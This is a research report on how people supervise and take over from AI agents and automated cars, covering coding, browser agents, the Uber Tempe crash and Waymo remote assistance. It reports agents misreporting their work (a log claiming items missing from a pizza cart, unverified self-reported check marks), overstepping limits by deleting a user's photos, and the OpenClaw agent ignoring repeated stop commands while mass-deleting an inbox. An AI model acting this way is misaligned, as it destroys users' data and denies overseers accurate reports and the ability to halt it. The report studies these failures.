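A visible failure made almost no overall difference to how many silent defects participants resolved, although the researchers had expected it to make people more careful on the next task. Participants resolved 38.9% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. But timing seemed to matter. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after the failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people careful and that one good result relaxes them again,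 though they call the evidence suggestive.

Eleven results from six people are weak evidence. On its own, 1 in 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 41%, and the uncertainty is greater still because most of the six people contributed two results. The researchers' test, which allowed for this, gave a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. On a simpler test of the counts, one more success among the 11 would have made the difference statistically insignificant. The six may also have been weaker programmers or faced harder defects. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but the researchers identify only two tasks that appeared in both groups.

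The proposed explanation doesn't fit the 9.1% very well either. If caution had simply worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, its level before a visible failure, rather than falling to a quarter of that. Perhaps a correct result after a failure makes people more careless than they were before the failure, but chance or an unlucky mix of people and tasks seems more likely. The finding justifies a larger experiment, but building a product around it, for example by showing users an artificial failure every few tasks, would be a mistake.

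### Whether relying on AI erodes the skill to take over

Dissanayake and colleagues found that programming skill was the only personal characteristic associated with success. If working with agents weakens that skill, people will become worse at finding and repairing silent defects. One of the 12 interviewees already felt "rusty" from generating all their code with AI. Bainbridge expected unused skills to fade, but beginners may never acquire the skill at all.

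The most direct evidence that people lose existing skills comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only one study that directly showed doctors performing worse without AI after using it. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on.

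The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

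However, a change in patients or workload could explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, including AI-assisted ones, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible source of bias. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may have hurried.

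The results with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues argue that AI looked helpful in earlier trials partly because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse without it. But a change in patients or workload would also lower detection both with and without AI, even if doctors had lost no skill.

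Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which differs from the Polish study's measure. The six experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, not significantly different from the starting rate. The study therefore found no lasting learning or loss of skill. It can't rule out a modest loss, because the estimate for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points or a rise of up to about two. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in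 the final phase.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once the AI is gone. That would make it a lapse in attention more than a loss of skill. Such a lapse would still matter to someone taking over from an agent, because takeovers happen while the AI is in regular use, as it was in the Polish clinics. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study in which doctors' detection rates without AI held up after AI was introduced, a result that the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls reassuring. But the doctors also gained experience over those three years, which could have hidden a small loss.

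### Learning to program with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment on acquiring a skill. The 52 participants were programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

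The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports it as 17% and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether people can find and explain errors, an ability they need when an agent's code fails. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

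Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Twelve participants relied on it mainly to write or repair their code, and the groups the researchers sorted them into averaged between 24% and 39%. Another 12 used it to build their own understanding, for example by asking it to explain the code it had written, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. The lowest-scoring group, four people who repeatedly asked the AI to find or fix errors, was also the slowest. The group that averaged 86% had only two people. Participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able from the start.

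The result runs against Anthropic's commercial interest, and random assignment makes it stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study. The evidence is narrow, though, because participants took the quiz straight after the task, and Anthropic says it does not know whether the scores predict long-term skill. The writer Tom Smykowski objects that the experiment measured how people learn something new, not how AI affects programmers in general (InfoQ, 2026). An experienced programmer who knows a library well might lose nothing by letting an agent use it. The experiment also used a chatbot rather than an agent. The Decoder points out that agents that need less human involvement could make the effect worse. Shen and Tamkin expect the same but did not test it.

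Other research also suggests that the effect depends on who uses AI and how. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, though people who were already struggling may have asked more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those who had qualified for elite competitions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that nobody has yet shown that AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled experiments can measure how people perform without AI, but only in small groups. Companies record millions of people using AI but do not see how those people perform without it.

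## Steering a web-browsing agent while it works

An agent that browses the web acts on other people's systems, where a booking or payment can take effect as soon as it clicks a button, so the user may need to step in while it is still working. A programmer, by contrast, can leave an agent's code unread for a day and fix it later. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype that Microsoft built to study how people step in while an agent works. The screen shows a chat with the agent beside its live browser, and the user can act in either.

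### Booking a shuttle

Mozannar and colleagues use the example of an employee who needs a shuttle to work the next day. The employee types the request, and the agent replies with a plan that lists a few steps in plain language. The employee corrects the booking link and clarifies the pick-up spot. The agent starts only after the employee accepts the plan, because a misunderstanding is easier to fix before the agent has acted on it.

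As the agent works, its actions appear in the chat under the relevant step, which collapses when complete. The employee sees the agent choose a seat, prefers another one, and clicks in the agent's browser, which immediately gives the employee control. After changing the seat, the employee tells the agent to continue. An on-screen notice reminds users who take over to tell the agent about any changes, so how smoothly the agent resumes depends partly on what they remember to mention.

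At the payment page, the agent calls the employee back to enter the payment details, then asks for approval of the booking. A component called the action guard determines which actions need approval. Developers label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is labeled always irreversible and needs approval, while scrolling never needs approval. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model judges each case. When the agent finishes, the employee can review its actions to check that it booked the right shuttle.

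A login calls for a similar handoff, because the agent's browser is separate from the user's and doesn't share its saved sessions. The agent can also ask for help with a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The researchers instructed it to ask for help only after trying everything else, a rule they settled on through informal use because they had no reliable signal of when an interruption is worthwhile. Two people in their user study couldn't get past CAPTCHAs even after taking control.

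To estimate the value of occasional help, the researchers had language models play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web research and reading files. The agent answered 30.3% correctly by itself and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. It asked for help in only 10% of tasks, but the simulated user also gave feedback on the agent's plans, and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. Those answers could account for much of the 21.6-point gain. The simulated user also replied immediately, which makes it a poor substitute for a person who may be away when the agent asks for help.

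### Errors people missed

The researchers also watched 12 people supervise three tasks at once: getting a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant's website, listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports how accurate the results were. The two papers share these tasks and several quotations, so they almost certainly describe the same 12 people and do not count as independent evidence.

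Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 aquarium calculations. In six of those, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

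In the one pizza order that failed, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the agent's log listed three items. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. Other participants noticed a problem and let it pass. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Participants could take over at any time, but this helped only with errors that they noticed and thought worth correcting.

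### Which displays helped people find errors

In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people, eight of them from the first group, to judge finished answers using three handmade displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display gave a written justification with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Each display came with two wrong answers and one correct one.

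| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The specification did best but took over two minutes longer, and its users went back to the agent's full record more often. Each display had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have done best because its tasks were easier. The researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement for some tasks.

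People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's approach looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake. Visiting the aquarium's website, finding the prices and multiplying them is a sensible approach even if one of the prices is a guess.

For the third study, the researchers linked a specification to the full record, so clicking a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with Magentic-UI's ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and set a soft limit of five minutes per task. The counts in the table below are calculated from the published averages.

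| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 3 min 53 s | 3 min 41 s |
| Average time when catching an error | 4 min 31 s | 3 min 50 s |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display because participants accepted two more correct answers. They did not catch more errors. They found errors 41 seconds faster, but the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Only the increase in confidence when people missed an error had an interval that excluded zero, and only barely (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations). That calculation treats several answers from the same person as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

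The green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers filled in the specification from the agent's own account without verifying it, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still received a check mark. Participants could use the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. People with less time or less interest in the answer would be less likely to repeat the task.

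### Supervision on manipulative websites

Some websites mislead visitors with dark patterns, which are designs that push people towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a consent box that is already ticked. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each and tested six agents on them. Agents that recognised a problem did not always act on it. For example, two agents noted that a box for sharing the user's information was already ticked and left it ticked.

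The researchers then had 22 people do eight tasks alone and supervise eight done by Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI has since retired. The supervised runs were recordings. Participants could pause the video, let it continue to signal approval, or skip it to signal disagreement, but they could not take over the browser.

People avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent, averaged across the 16 designs. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but their results table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines. The study split 22 people between two conditions, so each percentage is based on only about 11 people.

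Some of the improvement came from the agent itself. When the researchers tested Operator alone, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those 11, the average avoidance rate was 90% for people working by themselves and 98% for supervisors, who mostly only had to let the agent continue if the recordings followed the same course. On the other five, the average rose from 33% to 54%. Supervision seems to have helped most where the agent handed over a decision, though people still got nearly half of those decisions wrong. On a site that misled visitors into thinking they had to register, the avoidance rate fell from 40% to 25% with supervision.

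People often succeeded by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This protected them even when they had not recognised the manipulation. Ending a recorded task has no consequences, but a real customer would still need the product. Supervisors were slightly more likely than people working alone to report noticing no manipulation (66% compared with 59%). One said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which took attention away from the website.

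### When confirmations become a burden

Participants in the Magentic-UI study disliked requests that gave them nothing to decide. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a cart, and three found it excessive to approve a new plan they had just asked for. Four wanted to approve payments. Five wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions, for example about budget or diet before it recommended a restaurant, and two preferred to be asked several questions at once.

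Together these comments suggest that an agent should interrupt for serious consequences and for preferences that only the user knows. The form of the request also matters. Besides approving or refusing, four participants wanted the option to tell the agent what to do instead. In the failed pizza order, a single prompt before payment that showed the actual cart might have exposed the missing item, whereas a prompt for each item might not have.

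But these are first impressions from one-hour sessions. Supervisors in Tang and colleagues' experiment almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, but they had only eight tasks to supervise. Neither study lasted long enough to test whether people would start approving actions out of habit, as Claude Code's testers did after dozens of prompts.

### What the agent should tell a returning user

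Most participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later. Four found it easy to catch up, but two found it difficult, and one of them said that after missing a point "it's hard for me to go back." The table below lists five things a returning user needs to know, using an invented version of the shuttle booking.

| Item | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | A shuttle from the north gate, arriving by 9:00 | Tested only within a larger display |
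| What has been done | Seat 14 on the 8:10 is on hold | Tested most, with poor results |
| What is pending | Card details, before the hold ends at 18:00 | Requested by users but untested |
| What is uncertain | The agent assumed no return trip | Tested only within a larger display |
| What can be undone | Releasing the seat is free until payment | Untested |

The agent should report the latest version of the user's request because the request can change. Five participants added items to their order after seeing the menu. The specification similarly restated the request as requirements. People relied on it heavily, but it did not help them catch more errors.

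Reports of what the agent has done have been studied most, and the results are discouraging. A full list of actions was tiring to read, and a summary could make a flawed run look sensible. The pizza order suggests that the agent should report what is in the cart now rather than what it believes it added, but neither study compared the two kinds of report.

Magentic-UI tracks pending tasks with a progress bar and a red dot that marks those needing input. Five participants found the dot clear and two found it confusing. The dot doesn't show what the agent needs, and two people asked for a summary of where each task stood.

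The case for listing what is uncertain is stronger than the results alone suggest. An estimated youth price, for example, belongs on such a list. Six people in the second study praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. The third study tested assumptions together with check marks, links and highlighting, so its results don't show the effect of each. A list can also be incomplete, and two participants became suspicious when they saw few assumptions or none.

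The action guard already uses a judgement about whether an action can be reversed, but only to determine whether to ask before the agent takes it. Neither study gave people a list of what they could still reverse afterwards. Four participants wanted to return to an earlier step, change something and run the task again from there. This would restore the agent's place in the task but would not cancel a booking already made.

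### How commercial browser agents hand over control

OpenAI has changed its approach to logins twice. In its retired agent mode, the user took over the browser to sign in, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. The system took no screenshots during the takeover, which protected passwords but also kept the agent from seeing what the user had done. The agent then tried to continue from its earlier state, and sometimes had to set up the run again or ask for another takeover.

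The replacement, a browser that runs on a remote computer, originally stopped at any page that required a login or payment. It now gives the user a secure sign-in form, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. A second model first checks the request for signs of phishing, and the agent's model does not see the username or password. Users can therefore supply a login without taking over the task. The login lasts for later tasks until it expires, so those tasks no longer pause for a sign-in, when the user might have checked the agent's progress.

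ChatGPT still asks for confirmation before payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. It offers to let the user take over when it gets stuck, and users can also ask to take over. In July 2026, OpenAI advised users to check the website and recipient, the item or reservation details, any price or account changes, and the proposed action before confirming. That list covers the goal and the pending action, but not the agent's assumptions or whether the user can cancel later.

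Google's browser agent, Gemini in Chrome, presents a plan and waits for the user to click "Start Task", according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Google's instructions from April 2026 included no such step between the request and the work. The agent notifies the user when it needs them, and the user takes over and returns control with buttons labelled "Take over task" and "Give back task". According to Google's *The new era of browsing*, the agent will ask users to confirm or complete steps such as purchases and social media posts. With permission, it can also sign in through Google's password manager, so the user doesn't have to take over to do so.

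Users of Claude in Chrome can approve each action themselves or skip all approvals. They can also let an automated reviewer block unsafe actions or pause for their approval, which is the default in the browser's side panel.

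## Driverless cars: the driver who takes over and the remote worker who advises

A browser agent can wait at a payment page until its user comes back, but a car travelling at 44 mph covers about 65 feet every second while the person in it works out what is happening. Developers of automated cars have dealt with this in two ways. In one design, someone in the driver's seat watches the road and takes control when the software fails. In the other, the car slows or stops and sends a question to a remote worker, but the software stays in control of the driving. US investigators have documented a failure of each design.

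### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber required the operator, who was alone in the car, to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash using the car's sensor records and video from a camera facing the operator. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

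| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicted path is never in the car's way | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", still not in the car's way | Still looking down |
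| 1.5 | Classification changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classification changes to "bicycle", directly ahead; there is no longer room to steer around it, and the software holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
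| 0.02 | Software disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The software tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, and without that record it usually predicted that the object would stay still. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary or in another lane. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although its operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians during tests.

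Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it didn't signal to her that the delay had begun. After that, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding the limit. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road.

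### What Uber left to the operator

A television show was streaming on the operator's account throughout the trip, according to the streaming service's records. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

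Those few seconds mattered so much because Uber had removed other safeguards. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the top speed for which Volvo rated the feature, so the result may be optimistic. However, when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy on a closed course, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

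Until autumn 2017, Uber also had a second person in the passenger seat, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. After fitting a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave this job to the driver too. The NTSB concluded that a second person could have spotted the hazard and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. Supervisors could have noticed her phone use from the camera recordings, but they rarely watched them.

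Watching television at the wheel is misconduct, and a better employee would arguably have prevented the crash. But Uber's infrequent checks had found 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and more frequent checks would probably have found others. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in automation that rarely fails, and this operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

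The operator could respond to a clear alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that the software was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later. Whenever the car was about to leave its mapped area, it warned the operator and slowed down if nobody responded. But it gave her almost no warning in the emergency, when she had the least time to react.

When Uber resumed testing, it had removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to reduce an impact, and kept Volvo's system switched on. These changes work even if the operator is looking at a phone. Uber also brought back the second person and installed a camera system that alerts a driver who looks away for several seconds, but these measures still depend on someone responding. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

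### How long people need to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between a request or hazard and the driver's first response, such as braking or steering. The mean across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the means for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

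Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable collision or at least 15 seconds remained. In an experiment by Politis and colleagues (2018), cited by Zhang and colleagues, drivers given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average (standard deviation 9.3 seconds). People with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over, so the 19.8 seconds don't show how quickly the drivers could have acted.

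Comparisons within the same experiments give a better idea of what slows people down. Holding a device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, so repeated trials may make people look better prepared than they would be on an ordinary drive. Nearly all of the studies used simulators, and the averages left out people who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a generally safe takeover time because crashes are most likely among the slowest drivers. Earlier reviews were less cautious. According to one, less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds was adequate.

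Researchers can record when drivers look up, when their hands reach the wheel and when they first steer or brake, but these times don't show whether the drivers know what is around them. The Tempe operator turned the wheel about a second after she looked up, faster than the average for urgent situations but too late to help. In slower takeovers, a driver may promptly swerve into a lane they haven't checked.

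*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering, less steady lane position and moderately more crashes. The quick reactions may not cause the crashes, because an urgent hazard can produce both. The review also associates urgent requests with longer takeover times and heavier traffic with shorter ones, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found in their review. Setting one time limit for all drivers from either review's averages would be unwise.

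### A safe state in which to wait

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a low-risk situation that a car can reach by itself after a failure; the usual example is a complete stop. In the industry's classification, a Level 4 car handles all the driving within a limited area or set of conditions and must be able to reach a safe stop without a driver. If it has stopped somewhere suitable, the time to harm in the takeover condition can increase from seconds to minutes or longer, which is enough for a person in another state to help.

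How long a driverless car can wait depends on where it stops. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo robotaxi braked but hit a student on foot, causing minor injuries, and then stopped in its traffic lane. According to the NTSB, a remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The lane was acceptable immediately after the collision, but the kerb was better for a longer wait. The 911 call was also useful, and the worker did not need control of the car to make it.

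### How Waymo's cars ask for help

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. When the software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a question to a human remote assistance agent. The agent replies with an answer or a suggestion, and the software decides how to proceed. Waymo says its agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A separate Event Response Team in the United States handles crashes and safety incidents, and only that team can move a stopped car.

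Much of this became public after Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026. He complained that companies had disclosed little about how often cars need help, how many cars each worker handles, and what happens if the connection fails (Senator Markey's office, 2026). At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of the workers were in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Waymo later said it had four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities.

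Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents, including the Event Response Team, are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for about 43 cars, though not every car will be on the road at once. The fleet provides over 400,000 rides and drives over four million miles a week, or about 34 rides and 340 miles for every hour that an agent works. The agents can't supervise each journey the way Uber expected its operator to. Their workload depends on how often the cars request help.

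Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*, a summary of Waymo's letter to Markey, gives a typical one-way signal delay of about 150 milliseconds from US centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad. At 40 mph, a car travels about 9 feet in 150 milliseconds and 15 feet in 250. This delay would make remote steering difficult but hardly matters when a stopped car is waiting for an answer. The figures don't include the time a remote worker needs to understand the scene and reply. According to the same summary, Waymo's software resolves most of its requests before a person responds.

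### A wrong answer in Austin

By the time of the Senate hearing, regulators were already investigating Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened its inquiry in October 2025 after a media report of such an incident in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). School officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 violations, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update.

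NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the recall. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to collect students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law required. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

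The car had stopped correctly and could have avoided the violation by staying there until the bus left. Instead, the agent's answer sent it past the bus, so in this case asking a person introduced an error. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent answered "No". Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the reply, which might have made the signals seem inactive, but that is speculation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

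Waymo's distinction between advice and control is accurate for steering, but in this case one word of advice was enough to set the car moving. Senator Markey's office reports that all seven companies claimed their software would ignore dangerous advice, and says the Austin case casts doubt on that claim. More generally, software can reject a wrong answer only if it has evidence against it, and a car requests help when its own evidence is weak. Here the agent supplied the fact the car needed to judge whether driving on was safe.

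Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any "no" that would allow a car to pass a possible school bus, because a mistaken "no" sent an empty car past children boarding a bus. One agent could still answer "yes" alone, since that mistake would only have left the car waiting behind a line it was free to cross. The second check would take time and staff, and both agents might make the same mistake.

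One confirmed error doesn't show how often remote workers are wrong, and they may have prevented many more violations than they caused. Remote assistance may not have been involved in the other school-bus cases, such as the Austin incident of 25 March covered in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The worker who gave the wrong answer on 12 January was in Michigan, although the political argument has focused partly on workers overseas.

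### What carries over to software agents

Stopping partway through many software tasks is as safe as stopping a car in a parking space, but a half-finished data migration may be different. Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer accounts to a new database and deletes each one from the old database after copying it. After 40,000 accounts, it finds a date it can't interpret and stops to ask. The company's website still reads the old database, so those 40,000 customers can't log in until someone replies. Stopping prevents further deletions, but the harm to these customers grows the longer they wait.

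The agent could instead copy all the accounts, leave the originals in place, and switch the website to the new database at the end. It could then stop at any point before the switch without locking anyone out, although it would have to recopy any accounts that customers changed in the meantime. The safe state depends on the order of the steps, so somebody has to plan that order before the work begins.

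How an agent should stop also depends on what it is doing. An agent that is deleting the wrong files should stop at once, but one halfway through switching databases may need to finish or reverse the switch first, just as a car should clear a railway crossing before it stops. Either approach works only if the agent obeys the stop command, which the agent in the next case did not do.

A safe state is also no help if the software doesn't detect that something is wrong. Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian but didn't treat the changes as a reason to slow down. Davidov's agent had mistaken the folder of photographs for an empty one, so it had no reason to ask about it. Pausing when the interpretation keeps changing could be useful for software agents as well as cars, but it would not catch an agent that is consistently wrong.

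The Austin case shows the risk of an agent asking a short factual question when the answer could permit a harmful action. If an agent asks "Is this a test database?", someone who sees only its name may say yes, and the agent may then delete it. The question should state what the agent will do with each answer and show recent activity in the database. If nobody replies, the agent should leave the database alone.

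The takeover times measured in driving simulators don't apply to programmers supervising AI agents, who may need an hour to understand what an agent has changed. Staffing also differs. Waymo keeps about 70 remote workers on duty at all hours, checks their driving records, and tests them for drugs and colour blindness. A freelancer who leaves an agent running overnight probably knows the purpose of the work much better than a remote worker knows a street in Austin, but is asleep when the agent has a question. The agent then needs to reach a state that will still be safe in the morning.

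## The deleted inbox: an agent that did not obey its stop command

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, watched an AI agent clear out her Gmail inbox and couldn't stop it from her phone. Unlike Davidov, she saw the error while it was happening. In terms of the takeover condition, she noticed and understood it quickly but lost time trying to act.

The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini. The press accounts rely on her posts on X and her screenshots, and PC Gamer pointed out that the story could be untrue.

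### What Yue asked for and what she typed

Yue had told the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the same routine had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox. She admitted to overconfidence and a "rookie mistake". In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacked specificity. Good results on a small inbox were weak evidence that the agent would work on a large one, particularly if the larger size caused the failure, as she believes.

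Willison (2026) transcribed Yue's screenshot of the chat in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She then typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list, and another comment proposed looping until everything old was gone.

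From her phone, she could message the agent but not control the computer it was running on. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. She stopped the deletions by killing all the processes on the machine.

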